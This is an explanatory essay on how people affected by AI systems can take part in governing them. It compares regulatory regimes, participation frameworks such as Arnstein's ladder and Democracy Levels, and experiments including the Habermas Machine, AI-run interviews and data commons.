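Suppose a developer with 300 employees builds a tool that ranks job applications and sells it to a European retailer with 8,000 employees and a turnover of €2 billion. In tests, the tool wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified applicants who have taken long breaks from work, compared with 8 percent of other qualified applicants. Many people in the first group are women who stopped work to look after children. Somebody has to decide whether this gap of 4 percentage points is acceptable.

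Under the OECD guidance, the developer would speak to people with career breaks, recruiters and unions before choosing which past hiring decisions to train the tool on. It might invite some of them to review the test results. It should also encourage the retailer to consult its own workforce before using the tool. If the developer did none of this, a women's group could complain to a National Contact Point. The Contact Point might then publicly criticise the developer, but the developer could keep selling the tool.

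The UN principles would lead to similar conversations, scaled to a firm of 300 people. Rejected applicants should also have a way to complain.

A developer that followed the NIST framework would state how large a gap it tolerates. If it set the limit at 5 points, the tool would pass. The developer would consult people with career breaks only if it thought this necessary, and it could record the gap as an accepted risk.

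The EU due diligence directive would not apply to the developer, which is too small, but the retailer would have to comply from July 2029. The retailer would consult its employees and affected applicants, or their representatives, when it assessed discrimination in its hiring and when it planned how to correct it. It would not have to consult anyone about a later decision to monitor only the tool's overall accuracy, which could hide the gap.

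Under the AI Act, the developer would have to examine its data for bias, test the tool and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The retailer would have to tell applicants it was using the tool on them. If it also used the tool to choose staff for promotion, it would first have to inform those workers and their representatives. As a private shop, it would not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a city council using the same tool to hire people would. Neither the developer nor the retailer would have to ask anyone whether 4 points was too much.

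Under discrimination law, using the tool could be unlawful if the gap put women at a particular disadvantage and the retailer could not justify it, whatever the two companies considered acceptable. Legislators and courts, rather than the applicants, would then have set the limit.

### A hearing or a decision

The AI Act gives people one veto, over their own participation in a test. Before testing a high-risk system such as the hiring tool in real conditions, outside a regulator's supervised test programme, a developer generally needs the participants' informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. An applicant could therefore refuse to be a test subject but could not stop the developer from testing the tool on others and selling it.

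National labour law can go further, and the AI Act allows countries to keep laws that protect workers better than it does. In Germany, an employer needs the approval of its works council, a body that employees elect, for guidelines on selecting people for jobs, even when it uses AI to draw them up. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council could therefore reject a selection rule that penalised career breaks. But this power binds the employer that uses the tool, and it applies long after the developer has chosen the training data. The council also represents current employees, whose interests may differ from those of applicants.

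Unions want more workers to have this kind of influence. TUAC has called on governments to require consultation on AI and to make it easier for workers to unionise and bargain collectively. The second demand would shift more power to workers, because employers have to keep to the collective agreements they sign. OECD Watch's *Statement on the third meeting of the OECD's Inclusive Platform* (2026) calls on governments to pass binding laws that prioritise engagement and remedy. Such laws would make it harder for companies to avoid listening to the people affected, but would let those people decide only if the laws also required their consent. Under the current EU directive, the retailer could face a fine for failing to consult applicants about a remedy, but not merely for choosing a different remedy from the one they wanted.

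## How can one tell how much power participants have?

A retailer can truthfully say that it engaged with rejected applicants whether it heard them and then ignored them or let them choose the remedy. Researchers and campaigners have developed several tools for telling such cases apart. Some are based on who has the final say, others on how deeply people are involved in the technical work or on what changed as a result, so the same project can score well on one and badly on another.

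### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, equated participation with citizens' power to determine a plan or programme, and ranked the extent of that power on a ladder of eight rungs. She had been chief adviser on participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and took most of her examples from such programmes. She argued that participation without power lets officials claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

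| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support for their own plan | A neighbourhood council signs up for a $2 million-a-year service centre, unaware that it will only refer people to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem | A baby dies after a hospital sends it home, and the local agency invites the father to child-care sessions |
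| 3. Informing | Officials explain and citizens cannot negotiate | Black residents ask why the white district gets more playgrounds, and an official answers in jargon |
| 4. Consultation | Citizens give views, with no assurance that these will count | Officials ask a crowd to raise their hands if they favour a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise or hold a few seats, but officials judge the advice | Residents' committees advise on Model Cities plans |
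| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia residents hold 5 of 11 seats and review every plan before the city council sees it |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens have a majority or a veto | A residents' corporation in New Haven holds 11 of 21 seats and most of the planning money |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Alabama farmers elect the board of their own cooperative |

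Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

The ladder measures what citizens can insist on, which may differ from what they achieve. Planners in Denver wanted to teach poor residents to avoid overpriced local shops. The residents explained that these shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was still only consultation, because the residents could not have forced the change.

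Seats alone did not give people power. The Philadelphia residents' organisation received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organisers, planners and other specialists. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one, residents had won their share through angry demands.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs, that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc, and that the ladder leaves out obstacles such as racism and poor organisation. The ladder also puts each programme on one rung, although people may have a veto over an AI system's data and no say in its release.

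Researchers have since applied the ladder to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users in ordinary AI practice no higher than informing or consultation. Corsi, Melis and colleagues report in *From inclusion to illusion* that a study by Corbett and colleagues also found mostly consultation, which often served to legitimise decisions developers had already made.

### Involvement in the technical work

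Nesta, a British innovation charity, developed a scale specifically for AI and tried it out with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon. The OECD's *Participatory AI Framework* entry, in a catalogue of tools that the organisation lists without vetting them, describes four categories:

- **Consultation:** people give input outside the development process, for example in a poll or a deliberation, with no guarantee that it will affect the design.
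- **Contribution:** people complete one task in development, such as collecting or labelling data.
- **Collaboration:** people take part at several points, or help to examine the model and choose the features it uses.
- **Co-design:** all the groups involved discuss their needs and priorities at many stages, including what problem to solve.

This scale shows how closely people work on a system, which is useful for planning a project, but it can mislead as a measure of power. Someone who labels 1,000 pictures on the company's instructions counts as a contributor, one step above a citizens' panel that debates whether the company should build the system. Even co-design does not settle who decides when the groups disagree.

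The best-known critique of such claims centres on labelling. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned against "participation-washing" and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation as work includes training a model on people's data without their consent or pay. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting, mutually beneficial relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how developers build a model.

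Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise people's contributions as work, not to stop using them. They also want companies to fit each consultation to its context and to use the language of justice only for genuine, long-term partnerships. They propose a public database of failed projects, since organisers have little reason to publicise their failures. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) offers a shorter ladder that also covers people at the edges of a project. Its three rungs are being informed, consenting and having agency.

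*Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) observes that participation washing often grows out of good intentions. An outsider should therefore look at what participants were able to do, which is also easier to establish than what the organisers intended.

### Four questions put to 80 projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) assess a project with four separate questions: why people take part, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. They drew the questions from nine traditions, including participatory design, deliberation theory and social choice. Each answer falls into one of four modes. In the first, organisers consult people, for instance by having them rank options. In the second, they include people in discussing options that others have drawn up, and in the third, they collaborate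 with people on new options. In the fourth, stakeholders own the process and decide its rules and results.

The researchers applied these questions to 80 research papers on projects that used participatory methods to design AI. Two of the researchers coded the papers and resolved disagreements by discussion.

| Question | Common answers (projects out of 80) | Rare answers (projects out of 80) |
|---|---|---|
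| Why? | To improve the user's experience (80), to match people's preferences and values (52) | To shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
| What is on the table? | The user interface (80) | The model's type, features, goals or decision thresholds (8), whether to use AI at all (0) |
| Who is involved? | People whom the project's leaders chose (74) | People reached through established community relationships (6), community members throughout the project (3) |
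| What form? | Surveys, interviews and other ways of eliciting preferences (68) | The same people more than once (18), early discussion of the participatory process itself (0) |

The second row matters most for choices that measurement cannot settle. A decision threshold determines how many people a system wrongly flags. At most a tenth of the projects let participants comment on the trade-off involved in setting it. Most asked about screens and explanations, which affect how people see a decision more than the decision itself.

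The count of zero for ruling out AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review covered only papers about designing an AI system. A project that participants had stopped at the outset would probably not have produced such a paper. The sample also came from computing conferences, and commercial practice may be better or worse.

Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors help explain the pattern. Managers' targets, short funding periods and the pressure to publish left little time for participants. User experience specialists often acted as intermediaries between participants and engineers, so one researcher hardly got to talk to the participants. Another interviewee admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reject the idea that something is always better than nothing, because a token exercise can strengthen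 people who already have power or replace a more serious exercise.

Lupetti and colleagues looked at a narrower set of research, on participatory AI and social justice. They found 202 papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 and kept 26. Of these, 18 focused on the earliest phase, defining the problem. This seems to contradict the finding that participants mostly comment on interfaces, but the samples differ, and many of the 26 papers offer theory instead of reporting a project. Only five advocated or tried to establish a partnership in which researchers and communities share power.

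The largest group of papers had an "informing" relationship. The review calls this group the majority but cites only ten papers for it. It uses "informing" for an exchange of information, whereas Arnstein's informing runs one way, from officials to citizens. Two reviews can therefore both report "mostly informing" while describing different relationships. The 26 papers suggest that how early participants are involved is separate from how much power they have, since a researcher can ask a community about its problems at the start and then design the system alone.

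### How far authority has moved

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) uses levels to measure how far authority has moved from a single decision-maker, such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process. The paper bases these levels partly on the scale for self-driving cars, which describes how far control has passed from the driver to the machine. Its running example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

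| Level | Role of the democratic process | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | It informs the decision | The public recommends, and the company interprets the recommendations |
| 2 | It produces a finished decision that applies by default | The public's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
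| 3 | It makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules unless an established process finds them infeasible |
| 4 | It starts automatically under set conditions | Every new model triggers a binding process |
| 5 | It also governs itself | The public system decides when and how to revise the rules |

One organisation can be at several levels. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at Level 4, but its advice on general policy is only at Level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. So a high level shows that the company's management has given up power, but not that the people affected have gained it.

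The Level 3 exception for infeasible decisions also needs scrutiny. Arnstein's ladder counts it as placation when officials hear citizens' advice but keep the right to judge whether it is feasible. If a company can declare any expensive rule infeasible, its Level 3 process amounts to a Level 1 process. The framework therefore requires a procedure for such findings before the public decides, and an outsider would want to know who runs that procedure.

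Alongside the levels, Ovadya and colleagues assess whether a process is good enough to hold power. They ask, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can legally bind itself to the result.

### Tests of meaningful engagement

The OECD refers companies to ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) for methods. More than 300 people and groups contributed to the framework. Its three elements are a shared purpose that goes beyond the organiser's own interests, a trustworthy process, and visible impact on the organisation's decisions. A checklist breaks down the trustworthy process into inclusion, openness, fairness, respect, integrity and competence.

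The guide is the most practical of the tools. Before people agree to take part, organisers should tell them what cannot change. Afterwards, organisers should explain why they rejected any suggestions, because people expect reasons even though they don't expect to get everything they ask for. Campaigners can use the same tests to decide whether to accept an invitation to take part.

Its weakness is that an organiser can do well without giving up any authority. ECNL tried the framework with Amsterdam on "scan bikes", bicycles that use image recognition in public spaces. The city added lights and recognisable stickers to the bikes at residents' request. That is visible impact, and people can now tell when a bike is scanning their street, but it does not show whether residents could have refused the bikes. The framework's makers do say they hope to move beyond consultation to shared ownership,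 and they list the ability to refuse as part of meaningful engagement.

### A grid for stage and power

The grid below clearly shows both when people take part and whether anyone has to do what they say, which none of these tools does. People are informed if they only learn of a decision, and consulted if someone else decides after hearing them. They share a decision if their choices directly determine part of it, and they decide if others must comply. A dash means that none of the three cases clearly belongs in that cell.

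| Stage | Informed | Consulted | Shares the decision | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to go ahead | – | Amsterdam: Participation Council | – | – |
| Data, features and principles | – | Amsterdam: Participation Council; Collective Constitutional AI: public sample; WeBuildAI: stakeholders | – | – |
| Building the model | – | – | WeBuildAI: stakeholders | – |
| Choosing the tests | – | – | – | – |
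| Trial and use | Amsterdam: city councillors | WeBuildAI: stakeholders | – | – |

Amsterdam's Participation Council appears twice because its advice changed the welfare model's features but could not stop the project. WeBuildAI's stakeholders had more power in the middle of the process than at the start or end. Interviews with them supplied the list of factors for the food charity's algorithm, their own scoring models then made up the algorithm, and in daily use a dispatcher could ignore the result. The public sample in Collective Constitutional AI came close to sharing a decision about the experimental model, which the researchers trained on the sample's principles, but it was only consulted on the Claude models that people use.

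The choice of a bias measure would go in the empty row, but in Amsterdam the city made that choice. The last column is also empty, although all three projects are among the more serious attempts to involve outsiders.

Each entry has to name the people it refers to, because a project can leave some groups out altogether. The people who ate the charity's food, for example, would not appear in the grid.

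### Where the tools disagree

Ovadya and colleagues themselves rate Collective Constitutional AI as "arguably" Level 1. The other ratings below come from applying each tool's definitions to the case.

| Tool | Collective Constitutional AI | Amsterdam's welfare model | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnstein's ladder (8 rungs) | 4, consultation | 5, placation | 5, placation, with some partnership |
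| Nesta's scale (4 categories) | 2, contribution | 3, collaboration | 3, collaboration |
| Democracy Levels (0 to 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratings differ most for Amsterdam. The Participation Council repeatedly influenced the model's features, which is almost exactly what Nesta calls collaboration, but the city could still overrule the Council, so it had not transferred any authority. A city official could cite the rating based on influence, and a welfare recipient the one based on authority, without either misusing the tool.

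The ECNL tests give different results for the same case. Dropping age from the model was a visible impact, but the two sides hardly shared a purpose, since one wanted a fair algorithm and the other wanted no algorithm at all.

Applying the four questions from Delgado and colleagues to Collective Constitutional AI gives a similarly mixed result. Participants could propose their own principles, which is closer to collaboration than to choosing from a list. But the researchers selected the participants and set the cutoff for adopting a principle, and the participants mainly voted on separate statements.

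Even Level 1 may be too high a rating for WeBuildAI. Ovadya and colleagues call a process democratic only if it treats participants as equals in some essential way, and the charity's staff had the most voting power. Delgado and colleagues also question models that vote in people's place. In one project they studied, participants' priorities shifted so much while they were answering that a researcher compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target". If participants change their minds but their models keep voting on their old priorities, they have less power than the grid suggests.

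Ovadya and colleagues also specify two changes that would have raised Collective Constitutional AI's rating, neither of which required different participants or better software. The process would have been Level 2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for merging, rewording and accepting or rejecting the public's statements. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made it Level 3.

### What an outsider could ask to see

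Journalists and campaigners rarely have enough information to fill in a whole framework, but they can use documents to answer five questions that cover most of what matters.

- Who set the agenda? The invitation and the briefing papers show which questions were open. It helps to know whether participants could add one, and whether any of them did.
- Did anyone owe them a written response? Amsterdam's executive had to weigh the Participation Council's advice expressly, so an outsider could ask for its reasoning. A company that runs a survey usually owes nothing of the kind.
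- Could anyone say no, and to what? A veto should appear in a contract, a charter or a law. The right to leave the process is not a veto, since the project continues without the person who left.
- What changed? Versions from before and after show this better than a summary does, and ECNL and SocietyInside recommend public change logs. The developer should also say which changes it had already planned.
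- Who can reverse it? Amsterdam later abolished the Participation Council, and Anthropic replaced the list of principles to which it had added one from the public. A concession that the organiser can withdraw next year is worth less than one that needs the participants' consent to undo.

Ovadya and colleagues ask whether an organisation has committed internally, privately or publicly to following the result. Only a public commitment made before the process begins lets outsiders check whether participants got what they were promised.

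One easily overlooked sign of power is whether participants have money to hire their own experts. The Philadelphia residents could hire their own planners, while residents elsewhere depended on city technicians they distrusted. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a budget for an independent data scientist to check claims that a request is technically impossible. *The urban right to AI* adds rights to audit a system, conditions that trigger a pause and ways to contest decisions, because organised interests can capture a participatory body without enforceable power.

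Some of these documents may be confidential for good reasons, but a developer can describe who had a veto without revealing anything about its model. If it will not do so, outsiders have no grounds for assuming that participants were more than consulted.

### Is more power always better?

Arnstein favoured more citizen power, as the image of a ladder suggests, but she also listed the arguments against full community control and wrote that nobody should take them lightly. According to these arguments, community control can encourage separatism, break up public services, cost more and let opportunists from the community exploit their neighbours as outsiders did before. It may also clash with professional standards, and it can be a trap if people get responsibility for a programme without enough money to run it. Arnstein replied that residents felt every other way of ending their victimisation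 had failed. That is a good reason to try community control, but it does not show that control works better.

Ovadya and colleagues worry about binding decisions that come out of a bad process. If a company promised to adopt whatever rules won an online vote open to anyone, it would reach Level 3, but power would pass to whoever could organise the most accounts. Ovadya and colleagues would rather a process be shown to work before it gains authority. Their caution is sensible, but it also gives companies a respectable excuse for staying at Level 1, so it should come with a statement of what still has to be shown.

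Delgado and colleagues also do not treat ownership by stakeholders as the right goal for every project. Exercising power takes time. Some Model Cities residents were going to three to five meetings a week, and one AI researcher pointed out that participants "have a life to live". A person may reasonably prefer to rely on a good regulator rather than serve on a committee.

Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that more participation is not necessarily better, but they still focus on the top of the ladder. They complain that researchers who apply the ladder to AI rarely examine the laws and ownership that keep developers in charge. Participants might share every decision about one product while the company remains free to close the project or sell a different product. They therefore want legal backing for participants and research into other forms of ownership.

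Giving one group more power can also give it power over another. Arnstein deliberately divided people sharply into citizens and the powerful, which fitted the cities she knew. That division is harder to make in a food charity, where giving more votes to recipient organisations would strengthen their managers and might or might not help the people queuing for food.

A veto over a new system protects people only from that system, as the Amsterdam case illustrates. If the Participation Council had been able to stop the welfare model, no real applicant would have gone through a biased trial. But the caseworkers would have gone on selecting people by hand, with a bias that the city might never have measured.

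Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision burdens third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. By these criteria, welfare recipients have a much stronger claim to a veto over the software that selects them for investigation than chatbot users have to a veto over a chatbot's default tone, which they can change for themselves. But the Participation Council nominated its own new members, so it would first have needed a better way to show that other recipients wanted it to use a veto on their behalf.

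## Can participation work for systems that serve a billion people and keep changing?

Amsterdam knew whom its welfare model would affect, and those people had a council the city could consult about each new version. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the ways people will use it, so it cannot list everyone the model will affect. It may also replace the model within months of consulting people, and a careful consultation can take longer than that. Both problems have partial solutions. AI can make consultation cheaper, though it is better at collecting people's views than at substituting for people who are absent.

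### A model without a definite public

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, describe three differences between participatory methods and commercial AI:

- **Development:** companies build one system centrally, while participatory projects spread the work among the communities involved.
- **The public:** companies prefer a public they can calculate, such as a sample that matches the population by age and income. In participatory projects, people decide for themselves that an issue concerns them.
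- **The value of input:** companies tend to value it as a means to something else, such as a better product, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

Because of the second difference, a larger survey would not solve the problem. If one person in 50,000 is a midwife who uses a chatbot to translate for patients, a survey of 1,000 people will probably include none, and a survey of 100,000 will include about two. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Moats and a co-author, 2024) questions the assumptions behind OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, including that the public should be representative and that the aim is to extract abstract principles that people agree on. It suggests other forms of participation, perhaps without technology companies in charge.

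Young and colleagues do not think the conflict between participation and scale is inevitable. Commercial AI reached its present size because companies invested heavily in it, and the researchers argue that participation needs comparable investment in its own infrastructure.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic about general-purpose models. *Participation in the age of foundation models* argues that direct attempts to influence such a model run into a "participatory ceiling". Companies have little incentive to share control, particularly when they are not liable for what others do with the model. The questions also become too abstract. A teacher can say more about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom than about whether a chatbot should value respect above clear intentions. Public ownership would not remove the ceiling, because someone would still have to build a single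 model centrally to serve every purpose.

One proposal adds two layers on top of the base model. The first, the "subfloor", contains shared data, adapted models, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. A nonprofit, a union or a local government could own it. The second, the "surface", is a particular application, such as a tool in one hospital.

One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. The base model's developer knows little about how patients in a given city describe pain, and a single clinic has too few recordings to test every dialect. At the subfloor, patient organisations would therefore pool their data. One might collect African American speech and ask Black midwives which errors would endanger mothers. Another might collect the accents of an Asian American immigrant community and identify risks in mental health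 care. Together they would adapt a shared speech model and audit it for both sets of risks. Each hospital would then decide with its patients and staff whether to use the tool, and could add its own tests.

This gives people questions they can answer from experience, and spares each hospital from starting again. But the example is hypothetical, and the adapted model would inherit flaws from the base model. The subfloor organisations would need bargaining power to get those fixed. Suresh and colleagues suggest how they might get it with a second example, in which publishers and writers jointly license their work and demand its removal from existing training data. Acting together would make them harder for a developer to ignore.

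They also leave open who is liable when a fault in the base model passes through the subfloor and reaches a patient. Some decisions can be made only at the base. A hospital can refuse a transcription tool, but it cannot decide whether a developer should release a model that helps people make pathogens. The layers cannot replace a public limit on risk for dangers that do not depend on the application.

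### Who governs a system after its launch

An update could make a hospital's tool worse at understanding some patients, even if the hospital had chosen the tool carefully. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that methods for involving people in design have improved, but institutions that let them exercise authority over a running system remain underdeveloped. When a design project ends, control usually returns to whoever built or commissioned the system, even though new data, model updates and new uses keep changing it.

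The essay draws a possible solution from the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed their own fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. A commons in her sense has members and rules, unlike a resource that is open to everybody. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies her principles to AI, including monitoring, penalties that grow with repeated violations, legal recognition of the community's institutions, and several layers of government for resources that belong to a larger system. For example, village councils could control recordings of their residents' speech, while a national federation negotiated with developers. A company that broke the terms might first get a warning and later lose access.

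The comparison with fisheries is limited because a fisherman who breaks the rules can lose next season's catch, while a company that has already trained a model on the recordings keeps what the model has learned. A data commons therefore depends more than a fishery does on checking applicants before giving them access, and on courts that will enforce its licences.

Two projects are trying this approach. The Malawi Voice Data Commons, which New York University (NYU) leads with partners including the UN Development Programme, plans a service for reporting emergencies. People would call a toll-free number and leave a message in Chichewa, which AI would translate into English for the emergency services. According to NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons*, the project won a $100,000 award for a pilot. Community councils are supposed to oversee how it handles data, when it updates its models and where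 it operates.

In June 2026 the project held a workshop with traditional leaders, political parties, faith groups, disability organisations and others, according to the University of Malawi's *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform* (2026). Participants chose and ranked the kinds of emergency the service should cover, from natural disasters to gender-based violence. The service was not yet operating, so they were still taking part in its design. The first real test of the councils' power will come when they object to an update that the engineers want.

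In the Philippines, the NYU researchers are working with Kalinga State University on a collaborative that would let Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge, much as Te Hiku Media controls its Māori recordings.

The OECD.AI essay, written by someone involved in both projects, calls them early experiments. In Malawi, the travel, translation and payments needed for governance meetings cost more than typical AI development budgets allow, though the essay gives no total. Short-term grants may run out while the system is still in use. The councils may also mainly represent the men, age groups or ethnic groups that already dominate a community, and it is unclear whether they can act quickly enough in a crisis.

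### What deliberation costs and how long it takes

The figures for citizens' assemblies are clearer. Committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together for six weekends between January and May 2020 and cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate ran longer, from October 2019 to June 2020, with 150 members and a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

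A standing council avoids the cost of recruiting new people each time, but it isn't necessarily fast or cheap. Amsterdam's Participation Council took about half a year to reach its verdict on the welfare model, and the Philadelphia residents' organisation received $20,000 a month in the late 1960s, which would be far more in today's money.

Consultation can take many years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other affected people took part in several rounds of consultation, which led to an algorithm that weighs ten factors. Medical practitioners and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

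AI companies release models far more often than that. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). To review GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, an assembly on the British timetable would have had to start months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Cost is a weaker objection for a leading developer, since even the French budget is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A project like the one in Malawi could not afford that budget. The time an assembly takes is a problem only if people must deliberate about each release separately. If an assembly sets a rule for all future models, it has to deliberate only once, and the company can then test each model against the rule.

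### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers have tried to make deliberation faster. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which uses language models to write statements that people with different views can accept. In the experiments, 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

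Each participant first wrote a short opinion in private. One model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election and showed the group the winners. Participants ranked them, criticised the favourite in writing, and chose between revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

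To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups in which one participant acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a popular statement. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine is better than an experienced facilitator.

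The process also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that split four to one scored 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not increase in another experiment, in which participants only read and rated each other's opinions.

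In divided groups, an average of 29 percent of members held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 29 percent and the revised ones gave it 36 percent, so the machine did not simply ignore dissent. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions, a small fraction of the time Climate Assembly UK took. But it left out the expert testimony that usually opens such assemblies, and the machine cannot check facts. Participants also never spoke to each other, so they had less chance to build the trust that may help people accept a decision later.

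Its use for much larger groups is still a proposal. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who include several of the machine's developers, suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. People could check each stage, which they could not do if a model summarised 1,000 opinions at once. But the views of small groups could be lost. If 30 of the 1,000 people were deaf and the organisers assigned seats at random, about three quarters of the deaf participants would be the only deaf person at their table. A concern they share might then look like one person's complaint at each table.

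*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards agreement. The Habermas Machine's developers reply that people can endorse a statement that describes their disagreement fairly. For a decision about acceptable risk, though, an accurate record of who objects and why may be more useful than wording everyone can accept.

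People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They did not try such a system, so some might change their minds after using one. But a company that used AI to run a consultation about AI could lose many of the people with the strongest objections.

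### Interviews by AI

AI interviewers may be easier to use on a large scale because they ask each person separately. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the hopes of 80,508 Claude users, whom a version of Claude interviewed in 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Claude asked a fixed list of questions and followed up on the answers. At eight interviews a day, one human interviewer would have needed about 10,000 working days.

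*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared such interviews with human ones. The researchers randomly assigned students to text chats with either a trained but non-expert interviewer or a small AI model, and analysed 41 interviews. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 percent more text per interview. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few participants they could not rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students with the AI interviewer skipped questions. The researchers discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day because it had malfunctioned.

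In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), participants rated AI interviews as broadly comparable to an ordinary survey and more engaging in some respects. They gave different kinds of answers when speaking than when typing, so the choice of input method can affect what an organiser learns.

These studies support using AI to collect detailed views, but somebody still has to interpret those views. Anthropic had Claude sort the answers and assign each person one main wish. A user who wanted both more free time and a cure for a daughter's illness would be counted under only one. Anthropic says the results "help shape how we build Claude", which does not commit it to any particular change. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Longer interviews alone are unlikely to change that, because the same company still makes the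 decisions.

### Models that stand in for people

However fast the mediator is, participants still need time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Unlike the models in the Pittsburgh food project, which only ranked options, these representatives could also respond to arguments.

The accuracy of such stand-ins depends partly on the information used to build them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans using two-hour interviews with each. The simulations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as well as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Accuracy varied less between racial and political groups than it did for simulations based only on demographic descriptions.

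Simulations that rely on demographic labels do worse. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When the models were prompted to answer as members of a group, their answers tended to resemble what outsiders imagine the group thinks, and varied less than the members' real answers. A simulated panel of blind users could therefore seem diverse but repeat what sighted people believe about blindness.

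The Habermas Machine has a related weakness, because it relies on a model's predictions of what each participant would prefer. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and call for tests on particular groups. The finding that the machine gave minorities extra weight does not answer this concern, because "minorities" there meant people who held the less common opinion in their group, who may not belong to an ethnic or linguistic minority.

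Newer models may predict people better than the old ones in these studies. But a simulation based on an interview from last year cannot include a problem the person noticed yesterday, and it cannot consent to a risk on that person's behalf. Developers could reasonably use simulations to test a questionnaire or find likely objections before they talk to people, but they should not count the simulations as participants.

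### Decisions for an assembly, a standing body or an operator

A single public process can settle questions whose answers do not depend on the model version, such as whether a hospital may record patients without their consent, whether a chatbot may have romantic conversations with children, and how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless delay. These questions justify months of work because the answers can apply to many releases. Each answer still needs a review date, and a rule for reopening it earlier if a model gains an ability that the participants assumed it would not have.

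A standing body is better for questions that come up each time a system changes. For the transcription tool, these would include whether an update has increased errors for one dialect, or whether a company may use the recordings for a new product. The body could set a trigger for review in advance, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in any group's error rate, and let smaller changes go ahead without its approval. It would need access to the test results and a steady budget. For major changes, it would also need the power to keep the old version running until it had decided.

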